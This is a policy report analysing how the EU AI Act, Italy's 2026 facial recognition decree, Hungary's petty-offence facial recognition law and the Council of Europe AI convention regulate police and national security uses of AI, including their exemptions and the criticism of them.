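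In recital 32, the legislators justified the stricter rule for live searches on the grounds that they take effect immediately and leave little time to check or correct a match. This reasoning is fair for wrongful arrests but weaker for privacy, because police can use recordings to reconstruct weeks of a person's movements, whereas a live search shows only where someone is now. The two kinds of search are also hard to separate. The Commission notes that the same devices increasingly do both, and it treats the delay that distinguishes them as significant at least when the person has probably left the place.

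### Predicting crime and reading people

Article 5(1)(d) bans AI that predicts whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction is based solely on a profile or on personality traits and characteristics, such as nationality, debts or type of car. Unlike the ban on live identification, it applies to selling such a system as well as using it. The Commission gives the example of a tool that rates people's likelihood of terrorism by age, nationality, address, car and marital status. The article would probably also ban a tool that scores children partly by the risk levels of their siblings and friends.

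The ban depends heavily on the word "solely". Police may use AI to support a human assessment of a person's involvement in a crime if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts. According to Statewatch, they can apply such a tool to people they have already singled out, but not to a large dataset to single people out. The Commission wants any further element to be real, substantial and meaningful, so developers cannot avoid the ban by adding a token variable.

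The Commission is more lenient with courts. In its view, the ban does not cover a tool that helps a judge decide whether to detain an accused person before trial, even if the tool uses age group, income and employment status. The ban is meant to prevent decisions about people from resting on characteristics much like these. The evidence behind the accusation is an objective fact, but it may be a poor guide to whether the accused will commit another crime, which is what the tool predicts. The accused's protection then depends largely on whether the judge really weighs the other evidence.

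Predictions about places are also outside the ban. A police force may use AI to score districts by their risk of burglary or knife crime and send patrols accordingly. The ban can apply if the system uses a district's score to rate a person who lives there. A geographical tool can still affect residents without rating them, because more patrols lead to more stops. The Commission warns that historical crime data may perpetuate bias in predictions about people, and district scores can draw on the same police records. Annex III does not list purely geographical prediction, so the high-risk duties may not apply to it either.

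Border agencies have even more freedom than police, because the ban covers only criminal offences. They may therefore profile travellers for the risk of illegal immigration, subject to the high-risk rules and data protection law. Protect Not Surveil, a coalition of campaign groups, tried and failed to extend the ban to migration. According to Statewatch, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU bodies, found the exclusion of administrative offences unconvincing.

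Police and border guards may also use AI that infers emotions, which the Act bans only in workplaces and schools. It is banned there because of the imbalance of power between the person and the institution, and the EDPS pointed out that this imbalance is even greater with the police. A separate ban on inferring race, religion or political opinions from bodily features has an ambiguous final sentence about "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Statewatch, relying partly on the Spanish version, reads it as exempting police from the ban. The Commission's examples are much narrower, such as sorting child abuse images by scars or eye colour to find victims, and fit better with the EDPS's warning against a general exemption.

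### Lighter duties for high-risk systems

Most suppliers of high-risk AI systems, and most public bodies that use them, will have to appear in a public EU register. Systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control instead go in a closed section under Article 49(4), which only the Commission and supervisory authorities can access. Suppliers also provide less information for this section, and need not describe the data a system uses or its operating logic.

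Article 46 lets a market surveillance authority approve the use of a high-risk system before its conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements. The approval is for a limited period and requires exceptional reasons of public security. In an urgent case, police can start without approval and request it during or after use. If the authority refuses, they must stop using the system and discard the results. Statewatch objects that the Act gives no example of an AI system so useful in an emergency that police could not wait, and doubts that one exists. It adds that a police force using this exception does not have to send its impact assessment to the regulator, even though an outside check would be most useful for an untested system.

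Other exceptions affect how people and regulators learn what happened:

- Two trained people must normally confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it, but EU or national law can waive this for police and border agencies where it would be disproportionate.
- Police can delay or withhold notice to somebody affected by an AI-assisted decision if telling them would obstruct an investigation.
- When a police or border agency develops its own high-risk system, the technical documentation stays on its premises. Inspectors can see it there or obtain a copy, but only if they have the right security clearance.

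Statewatch complains that agencies control regulators' access to technical documentation. Requiring inspectors to have security clearance does reduce the number of people who can check the documentation, but an agency cannot lawfully refuse an inspector who has it. A lack of funding may be a bigger practical problem, since most inspectors will come from data protection authorities that Statewatch describes as underfunded.

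The EU's own border databases have the longest grace period. They include the Schengen Information System, which holds alerts on wanted and missing people, and ETIAS, the travel authorisation system, which will use algorithms to assess whether visitors pose a security or immigration risk. AI components that enter service in these databases before 2 August 2027 need not comply with the Act until 31 December 2030, except for its bans, which Article 111 keeps in force. Statewatch nonetheless calls this a total exemption until then. Travellers who apply from outside the EU may also lack the Act's right to an explanation, though data protection law may give them one.

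Ireland and Denmark have opt-outs because treaty protocols free them from some EU rules on police and criminal justice. *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the bans on live identification, biometric categorisation and individual risk assessment for law enforcement rest on the EU treaties' data protection article, while the other bans rest on the internal market article. Where the protocols apply, the two countries are not bound by the bans based on the data protection article, or by Article 26(10). Statewatch notes that Irish police must still respect data protection law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

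### What applies before December 2027

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before that date. The legislators explained that technical standards were late and governments had been slow to set up regulators, which made compliance more expensive than expected.

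| Date | What applies to police and border agencies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on live identification and on predicting crime solely from profiles, with their exceptions |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for new high-risk systems, including Article 26(10) on recordings |
| 2 August 2030 | The same duties for older high-risk systems whose design has not changed |
| 31 December 2030 | Duties for AI in the EU's large databases that entered service before August 2027 |

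For many police forces, the August 2030 date may matter more than the December 2027 one. A supplier that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before December 2027 can keep selling identical units under the old rules. A force could therefore buy an established face-matching program in 2028 and, on this wording, have no duty under Article 26(10) until August 2030. A significant change to the design would end the grace period, so police suppliers have a reason to leave a system as it is, even where a redesign would make it more accurate.

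Until the new duties start, other laws mainly govern police searches of recordings. The Law Enforcement Directive, the EU's data protection law for police, allows them to process biometric data only where strictly necessary and forbids profiling that leads to discrimination on grounds such as ethnic origin or religion. The European Convention on Human Rights also applies. In *Glukhin v Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia for using facial recognition to identify and arrest a peaceful protester. These laws can stop an abusive search, but they do not require a supplier to test and document its product, as the AI Act will.

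The conditions in Article 5 already apply, so police who use live identification cannot wait until 2027 to comply. The Commission expects them to carry out the impact assessment even though the article describing it does not yet apply. Its advice predates the Omnibus and assumed an 18-month gap between the two articles taking effect, but the reasoning should also hold for the longer gap.

No authority had announced any enforcement action under the Act's bans in their first year, but that does not show that police were complying. Governments had until August 2025 to appoint market surveillance authorities, and some were late. Companies that break the bans face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, but each government decides whether its own public bodies can be fined. The EDPS can fine EU agencies such as Europol and Frontex up to €1.5 million. Anyone can complain to a market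 surveillance authority, but people will rarely know that a camera scanned them if it found no match.

Data protection law has a longer enforcement record than the AI Act. The Commission cites decisions against facial recognition in French schools, a Dutch supermarket, and football grounds in France and Spain. None of these cases involved police, who have wider legal powers to process biometric data.

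### The case for the exceptions and the case against

When the Council announced the deal on the Act in December 2023, it said the changes it had won for police were needed so that forces could keep using AI in their vital work and keep sensitive operational data confidential. The Commission says predictive tools can help forces with few resources work more efficiently. Recital 33 justifies live identification on grounds of necessity, because finding a kidnapped child or preventing an attack can outweigh the intrusion on everyone who passes the camera.

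Statewatch puts more weight on lobbying. It obtained a document about the European Clearing Board, an informal group that senior police officers set up and that works with Europol's Innovation Lab. According to the document, the group's advocacy "triggered important changes in the Council position", including on remote biometrics and on whether police must publish which AI systems they use. Statewatch concedes that it is no surprise for police to lobby on a law about their own tools. The lobbying does not make their arguments wrong, but it took place out of public view, and one result was that the public cannot see the register of AI systems police use.

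Confidentiality does not justify keeping the whole section closed. Statewatch accepts that police may keep the details of an investigation secret, but argues that the public should know which methods they have. A register entry describes a type of system and who uses it, and contains no information about particular suspects. Criminals could learn from it, for instance, that a force can recognise people by their gait, so there is a case for withholding technical details. The legislators could have withheld those details and still published the name of each system and the force that uses it.

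EDRi objects to the exceptions in principle. Reclaim Your Face, a campaign EDRi coordinates, wanted a comprehensive ban on biometric mass surveillance. After the December 2023 deal, EDRi's Ella Jakubowska complained that the EU had taken steps to legalise live facial recognition in public. Legally, this is only partly right. The Act does not itself authorise the practice, and it now forbids live identification by police in any country it binds that has not passed a law allowing it. But a government that wants such a law can now point to a list of aims that the EU has approved, and its cities can install the cameras before the law is passed.

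## Police facial recognition in Italy and Hungary

Italy and Hungary have changed their laws on police facial recognition since the AI Act's bans took effect in February 2025. In 2026 the Italian government wrote a decree that relies on the exceptions to Article 5's ban on live identification. Hungary let its police use facial recognition on people suspected of any petty offence, including attending a banned Pride march, which is not on the Act's list of serious crimes.

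### Two Italian systems without a legal basis

In April 2021 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, found that a live facial recognition system called SARI Real Time was unlawful. The interior ministry had acquired it for migration and public order work. According to Statewatch's *Italy*, the system had no legal basis for processing biometric data, and the ministry had planned it as a form of indiscriminate surveillance.

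That same year, another system began operating at Rome's Olympic Stadium. IrpiMedia, an investigative outlet, found that whenever it was on, cameras at the entrances took seven photos of each person entering. The interior ministry managed the system, and no law regulated it. It ran until the Garante secured its suspension in May 2025. The lawyer Francesco Paolo Micozzi told IrpiMedia that the system processed data unlawfully. The new decree could supply the missing legal basis, and IrpiMedia warned that it could bring the system back.

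### The draft of June 2026

Ministers approved a first draft on 10 June 2026 and sent it to parliament two weeks later. Parliament had delegated the matter to the government in a 2025 law on AI, so its committees could only give an opinion. The draft, published as the Camera dei Deputati's *Atto del Governo n. 418* (2026), had separate rules for preventing threats, investigating crimes and searching recordings.

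Article 8 allowed live identification for two of the three purposes the AI Act permits: preventing threats and finding victims or missing people. A provincial police chief or another senior officer would apply to the public prosecutor in the district capital. The prosecutor could approve a search for specified people in a defined area, either for one event or for up to 15 days. The approval could be renewed for 15 days at a time as long as the conditions still held. In an emergency, police could start after telling the prosecutor orally, but had to apply in writing within 24 hours. The prosecutor then had another 24 hours to decide.

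The draft also applied a secrecy rule from Italy's law on preventive wiretaps to these searches. Under that rule, the results can guide an investigation but cannot serve as evidence at trial, and police may not mention them in the case file. Someone identified this way would probably never find out, and so could hardly challenge the search.

For criminal investigations, the draft added an article to the code of criminal procedure. Police could use live facial recognition to find suspects in the serious crimes for which the AI Act permits it, and fugitives wanted for those crimes. A judge had to authorise the search at the prosecutor's request. In an emergency, police could start without authorisation, and the judge could rule up to 72 hours later.

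The rules on recordings were looser. Under Article 10, police could run facial recognition on footage after any offence or attempted offence to identify people they already suspected from images and other objective evidence. The officer in charge of public order, or the one investigating the offence, was responsible, and no judge or prosecutor had to approve the search. This largely followed the AI Act, which requires no authorisation for a first identification of a suspect.

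The most contentious paragraph was Article 10(3), on places and events that raise public order concerns. The system would process the face of everyone who entered and store the biometric data locally, with the person's name and seat number from the scanned ticket. If someone then committed an offence, police could compare the suspect's face with this database. The data would be deleted after seven days. Organisers and venue managers could install the equipment at their own expense and lend it to the police free of charge.

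*Osservazioni e raccomandazioni in materia di utilizzo di intelligenza artificiale* (2026), a submission to the lower house, the Camera dei Deputati, argued that this openly breached Article 5(1)(e) of the AI Act, which bans AI systems that build facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of images from the internet or CCTV. The draft itself defined untargeted scraping as the automated, indiscriminate and large-scale collection of faces from the internet or CCTV footage to create such databases. Processing every face at the gates of a full stadium comes close to that, though the government could reply that legislators did not have a local database kept for a week in mind when they wrote about scraping.

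### The Commission's warning and the postponed vote

The draft attracted little political attention until 29 July, when a Senate committee approved it and a public row began. According to the OECD's *Italian Government Faces Backlash Over Expanded Police Use of AI Facial Recognition* (2026), the opposition argued that the decree threatened privacy and fundamental rights, opened the way to mass surveillance and gave judges too small a role. Padella (2026), in *Il Grande Fratello d'Italia*, made a similar complaint about the collection of biometric data and described predictive policing as an obvious problem that was being avoided.

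On 30 July journalists asked a European Commission spokesperson about Italy. Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, Ue* (2026) quotes the spokesperson as saying that facial recognition in publicly accessible spaces is a prohibited practice, because the Commission does not want AI to track where people go every day. Eunews' *EU warns Italy over facial recognition* (2026) gives a fuller version, in which the ban applies "barring strictly limited exceptions". The shorter version wrongly implies that Italy could not allow any live identification. The spokesperson also said that the Commission did not have all the facts on the Italian decree and was not prejudging it. The Italian press treated the answer as a reprimand, but the Commission had not found the draft decree unlawful.

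The European affairs committee of the lower house postponed its vote the same day. Euronews' *In Italia polemiche per il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026) attributed the postponement to criticism from the opposition. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition* series attributed it to an objection from Forza Italia, one of the governing parties. The party's rapporteur, Cristina Rossello, had submitted a highly critical opinion and called for "clear rules, robust safeguards". Both may have contributed, but a government with a majority can ignore the opposition more easily than a coalition partner.

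The government answered that Italy would continue to respect the AI Act and that verifying this was the judiciary's job. Sources in the prime minister's office pointed out that Italy had been the first country in Europe to adopt a general AI law. The draft's text also partly supported the decree's defenders, since Article 10 forbade general or indiscriminate biometric identification. A submission to the Camera dei Deputati (2026) presented the exclusion of mass surveillance as one of the decree's central principles. Critics objected that the system would process everyone's face first and apply the ban only to the later search.

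### What changed on 4 August

The Council of Ministers approved a revised text five days after the Commission's remarks. *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (il Giornale, 2026) lists the new safeguards as checks by both a prosecutor and a judge, no permanent biometric archives, deletion after seven days and a stronger role for the Garante. Several were already in the June draft.

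| | Draft of June 2026 | Text approved on 4 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Live search to prevent a threat or find a victim or missing person | Allowed; prosecutor authorises | Allowed; prosecutor authorises |
| Live search for a suspect | Listed crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years; judge authorises | Government says prosecutor or judge reviews every use; no reported change to the crimes |
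| Search of recordings | After any offence, to identify people already under suspicion | After an offence, to confirm the identity of someone already under suspicion |
| Faces of people entering an event | Biometric processing of everyone on entry | Images only, with no biometric processing before an offence |
| Deletion of event data | After seven days | After seven days |
| Permanent biometric archive | No express ban, but event data expire and police may not use scraped databases | Ruled out |
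| Garante | Consulted before police install cameras for searching recordings; notified after live searches | Stronger role, but its condition on deletion not fully met |

The main concession was to drop the biometric processing of people who had done nothing wrong. Il Post's *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica* (2026) also describes the collection of biometric data in public places as the point that changed most. The police no longer start with a biometric index of the crowd, but they may still keep the images for a week. If an offence occurs, software can quickly turn a stored image into a searchable faceprint, so spectators remain identifiable for those seven days.

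Police use of live identification is legal in Italy, within limits, because Article 8, on live searches, survived these changes. Il Sole 24 Ore reviewed the approved text on 10 September, while it was still awaiting publication in the Official Gazette, and found that police may use live identification in public places to prevent specific threats and to search for missing people and victims. Reports of the changes gave the impression that the government had given up live identification. The newspaper il Giornale, for instance, wrote that police could use the systems only after a crime, to confirm the identity of somebody they already suspected, but that restriction comes from the rules on recordings.

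Under the "double check", the judiciary reviews every use, with the task divided between prosecutor and judge, according to Francesco Paolo Sisto, the deputy justice minister. That was already the arrangement in June. In Il Sole 24 Ore's account of Article 8, the prosecutor alone decides on preventive searches, without review by a judge.

This is probably the decree's weakest point under EU law, because the Commission doubts the independence of prosecutors who supervise police work. Italy can argue that its prosecutors are independent of the government and that, in preventive work, they have no case to prosecute yet. But if the threat turns out to be real, the same office may well prosecute the case. Italy also accepted the opposite view after the CJEU's 2021 judgment on prosecutors and communications data, when it gave judges the power to authorise access to phone records.

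### The Garante's condition

The Garante had endorsed the draft, with conditions, in its Opinion 531 of 14 July. Police who search without authorisation must stop, delete the data and not use the results, except for data "lawfully obtained on another legal basis". The Garante wanted, as one of its conditions, the law to define when this exception applies, because a vague one would substantially weaken existing safeguards. The government added only a reference to Italy's 2018 decree on police data. Il Sole 24 Ore reported that the issue was one reason for the delay in publication.

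The Italian wording is broader than the similar exception in the AI Act's preamble, which covers only input data, such as a suspect's photograph from an old case file. Police might use the Italian version to keep footage from the unauthorised search itself, arguing that the cameras were there lawfully for ordinary security.

The draft also allowed a judicial authority to delay notifying the Garante of a live search for three months and to extend the delay once. Police could report several similar searches together. The AI Act requires notification of each use, so collective notices are acceptable only if they account for every search. Notices had to include the result, so the Garante could work out how many searches succeeded if the police filled them in properly.

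### From permission to use

The rules took effect on 30 September, according to Zazoom's *Da oggi la Polizia può usare le telecamere IA* (2026). The next day McConvey (2026), in *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition*, described this as a deployment, but only the legal permission began on 30 September. Police need an impact assessment and an authorisation before a first search. The June draft also left minimum standards of accuracy and checks for bias to a later decree by the interior minister, with no deadline. We cannot tell from the entry into force whether police have scanned anybody yet.

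### Hungary and the banned Pride march

In March 2025, Hungary's parliament passed a law prohibiting assemblies that breach a 2021 ban on showing or promoting homosexuality to minors. Members of the governing party had submitted the law the day before, and it was aimed at Budapest Pride. People who attend a prohibited assembly commit a petty offence and face a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about €500). The law also extended police facial recognition to all petty offences. Police can send a picture of an unknown person to the state's forensic institute, which compares it with a register of photographs from identity documents.

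The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, EDRi and other groups argued that this breaches Article 5. If the police identify marchers live, the breach is hard to deny, because attending a march is neither on the Act's list of crimes nor a threat to life, and Hungarian law does not require a judge to approve the search. It is unclear whether the identification is live, because officers send still images to an institute, which looks more like a search of recordings. The groups answered that the system can identify people while they are still marching. The Act's definition of real-time identification includes short delays so that police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes.

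On this argument, the Hungarian law could allow some searches that breach the Act and others that do not. A search during the march would fall under the ban, but a search of the footage a week later probably would not. The Act's conditions for searching recordings do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and because they refer to criminal offences, it is unclear how they would apply to petty offences. As of late 2026, marchers identified afterwards have to rely on data protection law and on their rights to privacy and free assembly. The Strasbourg court's judgment against Russia in Glukhin shows that these protections are serious, but it came years after the arrest.

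Hungary defended the ban on the march as child protection. When Commission President Ursula von der Leyen urged the authorities to allow Pride, Viktor Orbán, then prime minister, told the Commission to stay out of member states' law enforcement. His objection does not answer the argument about Article 5, because the AI Act expressly covers law enforcement. The national security exclusion would not help Hungary much either, since fining people for joining a parade has little to do with protecting the essential functions of the state.

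The Commission said in 2025 that it was examining the law, but it had opened no infringement procedure over facial recognition by the march on 28 June. It had already taken Hungary to court over the 2021 law on which the ban is based, and in June 2025 the Advocate General advised the CJEU to rule against Hungary. Such a ruling could remove the reason for banning Pride, but it would not by itself stop police from using facial recognition for other petty offences.

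More than 100,000 people marched in Budapest Pride despite the ban. The city's mayor had declared it a municipal event, and in July the police announced that they would not penalise those who attended. Prosecutors later charged the mayor over organising the march, a charge that did not require facial recognition.

### How much Article 5 restrained the police

In Italy, Article 5 influenced the government's decree, which repeats the Act's aims, its list of crimes and its 24-hour limit for urgent applications. But the exceptions also gave the interior ministry a legal basis it had lacked. In 2021 and 2025 the Garante could object that no law allowed the ministry's systems. A law has allowed them since September 2026, so the Garante now has to argue about conditions instead.

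The protection that critics won in August concerned the storage of spectators' faces more than the exceptions for live identification. It came after the Commission, the opposition and Forza Italia all objected within a few days. Nobody can say which objection was decisive. Without a reluctant coalition partner, the government might have kept the paragraph and waited for the Commission to sue.

Hungary's police also held back, but the size of the crowd and the mayor's involvement explain their restraint at least as well as the AI Act does. Although police issued no fines, the Hungarian law may still have kept some people at home for fear of the cameras.

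Only records of actual searches would show how police behave. The Italian draft required every live search to be logged automatically and the logs to be kept for five years, but only the competent authorities could read them, so the public will have to rely on the Commission's annual figures.

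## The Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law is open to many states outside the EU, including the United States, Japan, Canada and Israel, which all helped to negotiate it. It is far less detailed than the EU's AI Act, and its exemption for national security is wider.

### Who wrote the treaty and what it requires

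Governments negotiated the treaty in the Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which met ten times between April 2022 and March 2024. The 46 member states took part, along with the EU and 11 other states: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. According to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), 68 representatives of civil society and industry joined as observers. They could attend the plenary meetings but not the drafting group, which admitted only potential parties. Ævarsdóttir (2024), who followed the talks for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, complained in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the drafting group settled the treaty's scope at the very end and left the plenary no time for meaningful debate.

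The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) reproduce the convention's full text. Each party must have measures to keep AI consistent with human rights and to stop people using it to undermine democratic institutions. These measures must include identifying and documenting risks and, where appropriate, testing systems before first use. People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must be able to complain and to get enough information to contest a decision. An independent body must oversee compliance with these obligations, and each party must consider whether to ban some uses.

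Governments have wide discretion in how they meet their obligations under the convention. They may "adopt or maintain" measures, so existing laws can be enough, and so can administrative guidance. The drafters did not intend to create new human rights. The treaty has no court. Parties report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can make recommendations, and parties settle disputes by negotiation or another peaceful method they agree on.

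### National security, defence and policing

Under Article 3(2), a party "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". Each government may therefore choose to apply the treaty to its intelligence service or leave the service's work out entirely. The paragraph adds an "understanding" that the exempt activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect the party's democratic institutions and processes.

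Paragraph 32 of the explanatory report presents this understanding as an obligation. If a security operation interferes with human rights, it must have a basis in law and respect the essence of those rights. It must also be necessary and proportionate, but only "as applicable" under the human rights treaties the state has joined. Article 3(2) therefore adds little to what a state already owes under those treaties. The reference to democratic institutions may add something, but it covers only the party's own institutions. An agency that used AI to manipulate an election abroad would not breach this clause, though it might well breach other international law.

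Paragraph 32 also contains the main limits on the exemption. The exemption applies only "if and insofar" as an activity relates to national security, so the treaty still covers a dual-use system's other uses. The treaty also covers regular law enforcement, including work against threats to public security, as long as national security interests are not at stake. The treaty itself does not spell out any of these limits, and the Council of Europe states at the start of the explanatory report that the report is not an authoritative interpretation. A government that wanted a broader exemption could argue from the words "related to" in the article.

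Those words make the treaty's exemption wider than the AI Act's, which requires an exclusive purpose. A police anti-terrorism unit that uses face recognition both to stop a bomber and to build the case against him stays under the Act because it has two purposes. Under the treaty, the unit's work clearly relates to national security, and even the explanatory report says the treaty covers police work only when national security is not at stake. The government would decide, at least at first, whether it was at stake. It would not have to report how often it made that decision, because the reporting duty in Article 24 covers only what a party does to apply the treaty.

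Article 3(4) excludes "matters relating to national defence" from the treaty's scope and, unlike the national security exemption, has no clause about respecting international law. The drafters took the wording from the Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949, which keeps defence out of the organisation's remit. They added in paragraph 36 of the explanatory report that international law still covers military AI. Even so, the missing clause gives a government some reason to describe the work of its military intelligence service as defence.

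Article 3(3) also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

### Private companies and security contractors

The treaty applies in full to public authorities and to "private actors acting on their behalf", which according to the explanatory report includes companies working under a government contract. For other private activity, Article 3(1)(b) requires each party to address the risks, either by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures", which may be voluntary. Each party must declare which approach it has chosen.

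In *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, Babická and Giacomin, writing as staff of the International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organisation, cite media reports that the United States, Britain, Japan and Israel had wanted to leave the private sector out of the treaty. They object that neither the treaty nor the explanatory report makes clear what "other appropriate measures" are.

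Norway declared that it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies, while Ukraine declared that it will take other measures. Suppose the treaty were in force for both countries and a company ran the same face recognition system for four customers in each.

| The company's customer | Norway | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| Police investigating ordinary crime | Full treaty | Full treaty |
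| Supermarket | Full treaty | Other appropriate measures |
| Intelligence service | Treaty not required | Treaty not required |
| Army, for national defence | Outside the treaty | Outside the treaty |

The declaration affects only the company's work for the supermarket. When the company works for the intelligence service, it acts on behalf of a public authority and the full treaty would normally apply, but Article 3(2) exempts the government from applying it. The explanatory report extends that exemption to security activities "regardless of the type of entities" that carry them out. This phrase is not in the treaty itself, whereas the AI Act includes it in the article that contains the exclusion.

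A product can also move from one exemption to another as it is developed, sold and used. A Ukrainian start-up that develops a surveillance tool on its own initiative is doing research, which Article 3(3) largely exempts. If it then offers the tool for general sale, Ukraine can take other appropriate measures instead of applying the treaty's full obligations. Once an intelligence service hires the start-up to run the tool, the national security exemption in Article 3(2) applies. The full obligations might never apply to the tool unless the police or another public body with no security role also used it.

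The drafters knew that governments buy surveillance technology from companies. The draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published on 18 December 2023 included one version of the preamble that mentioned states using AI for repression, "often by leveraging private sector tools". The final preamble still opposes repressive uses, including arbitrary or unlawful surveillance, but no longer mentions private sector tools.

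### From the 2023 draft to the final text

The December draft contained four options for the national security clause. The table compares them with the final text and the change the Parliamentary Assembly later proposed.

| Version | Activities it covers | Compliance with international law |
|---|---|---|
| Options A and A2, December 2023 | Protecting "essential" national security interests, with intelligence work as a possible example | A condition ("if") |
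| Option B, December 2023 | Measures that the party itself "determines are necessary" for national security | Measures have to be consistent with it |
| Option C, December 2023 | Activities "necessary" to protect essential national security interests | A condition ("if") |
| Final text | Activities "related to" protecting national security interests | An "understanding" |
| Assembly's proposal, April 2024 | Activities "necessary" to protect national security or defence interests | A condition ("if") |

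The negotiators rejected option B, under which each government would have judged its own measures. But the text they agreed on is looser than the other options because it drops the word "essential" and replaces a condition with an understanding. Under options A and C, an agency that used AI to track journalists unlawfully would have lost the exemption, and the treaty's duties to document the system and let people complain would have applied. Under the final text, the tracking is still unlawful, but it is uncertain whether the agency would lose the exemption, and nobody has the authority to decide if the parties disagree.

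The draft's defence clause excluded AI systems "used for purposes pertaining to national defence". The final text excludes "matters relating to national defence", which may cover more because it does not depend on how a system is used. One option in December would have applied the treaty to everybody, including private companies. Ævarsdóttir preferred this option but would have accepted a version that let states opt out under strict conditions, because full coverage would still have been the default. She called the agreed text, which has no default, a system "à la carte".

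### The objections

Critics raised the problem well before the final round. The conference that represents international NGOs at the Council of Europe (CINGO) proposed two alternatives in its 2023 position paper, *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI*. The treaty could not mention national security at all, leaving national courts to weigh it against people's rights under existing human rights treaties. Or it could mention national security only as a ground for restricting rights, where the restriction was clearly established by law, necessary and proportionate.

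About 50 organisations, from Reporters Without Borders to the European Broadcasting Union, signed ARTICLE 19's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* shortly before the last plenary in March 2024. They asked negotiators to cover the public and private sectors equally and to reject "blanket exemptions" for national security and defence. They argued that nothing justified unconditionally waiving the safeguards that normally apply in these fields. A separate letter to Antony Blinken, then US Secretary of State, suggested that if the United States feared a conflict with its own law, it should seek a derogation for itself instead of asking every other country to give up safeguards.

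That suggestion had the practical advantage that an individual reservation would have been public and applied only to the state that made it, while all parties can use Article 3(2) without giving notice. The final treaty allows no reservations except one for federal states.

The Council of Europe's human rights commissioner wanted any exemption to be based on law, necessary and proportionate. Ævarsdóttir took much the same position, writing that she could compromise on private companies but could not accept a full exemption for national security. She pointed out that the Council of Europe's competence in this area is not limited. This is a strong argument, because the EU justified its own national security exclusion by the limits of its powers, whereas the Council of Europe's statute excludes only defence.

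In *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), an opinion of 18 April, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe adopted her two amendments. They would have deleted the defence exemption and replaced Article 3(2) with a clause close to option C, which would have let each party "restrict" the treaty's application. In this report's terms, the new clause would have turned an exclusion into an exception. However, it required the security activity to be necessary but not the restriction, so a government with a good reason for an operation might still have set aside every treaty duty that applied to it.

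The *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (Committee of Ministers, 2024) already contained both exemptions in almost exactly their final form when the Assembly received it in March. The ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May without either amendment.

### The drafters' reasons and the reply from human rights law

The drafters explained the defence exemption by referring to the Council of Europe's statute. Paragraph 32 describes how far the national security exemption extends but not why states wanted it. One likely reason is that the treaty had to suit governments with very different legal systems. Ævarsdóttir accepted that a treaty with global reach needed flexible wording and thought it unrealistic to reopen the compromise on private companies. Another likely reason is consistency with EU law. According to Babická and Giacomin, the European Commission lobbied to explicitly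 exclude AI developed only for national security and defence, to match the AI Act.

The drafters respond to critics that exempt activities remain subject to international law. This includes the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR), which binds all 46 Council of Europe members and applies to their security services. Babická and Giacomin agree that it also applies to defence. Its Article 15 lets states suspend some rights in wartime, which would be pointless if the ECHR did not apply then.

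Both defenders and critics of the national security exemption can cite the fact that the new treaty creates no new rights. Defenders can say that the exemption therefore takes none away. CINGO argued in its comments to the Assembly that if the treaty only adapts existing rights to AI, and those rights already allow for national security, a special loophole is hard to justify. The exemption does deprive people of the treaty's preventive protections, such as risk assessment, testing before first use and documentation that helps someone to complain. But the treaty's preventive duties are vague, and the European Data Protection Supervisor described its provisions as largely declarative, so people lose less than they would from an exemption from the AI Act's detailed requirements.

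The reply is much weaker for states outside Europe. CINGO made this its main point in 2023, when it warned that countries such as the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Mexico could join without being bound by the ECHR. The five non-European states that have signed are all parties to the UN's International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which prohibits arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy. People in Canada and Uruguay can complain of violations to the UN Human Rights Committee, whose findings are not formally binding, but the United States, Japan and Israel do not accept such complaints. Uruguay also accepts the judgments of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights.

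The American position leaves the largest gap. The United States has long maintained that the Covenant does not apply to its conduct outside its own territory, and it has declared that people cannot rely on the Covenant's main articles directly in American courts. On that view, when an American agency uses AI to sift the communications of foreigners abroad, the human rights law mentioned in Article 3(2) hardly restricts it. The agency must still obey American law, but that would be true without the treaty.

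CINGO's second alternative would have put necessity and proportionality requirements in the treaty itself, so they would have bound non-European parties too. It would not have created a court to enforce them, and it might have kept the United States from signing. Whether the exemption was worthwhile therefore depends partly on whether non-European states ratify the treaty, and none has so far.

### Signatures, ratifications and declarations

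The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. By its second anniversary it had 21 signatories, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists them as the EU, 15 Council of Europe member states (including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine) and five other states: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. No EU country has signed individually.

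Only the EU has ratified the convention. The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The EU then ratified it on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026).

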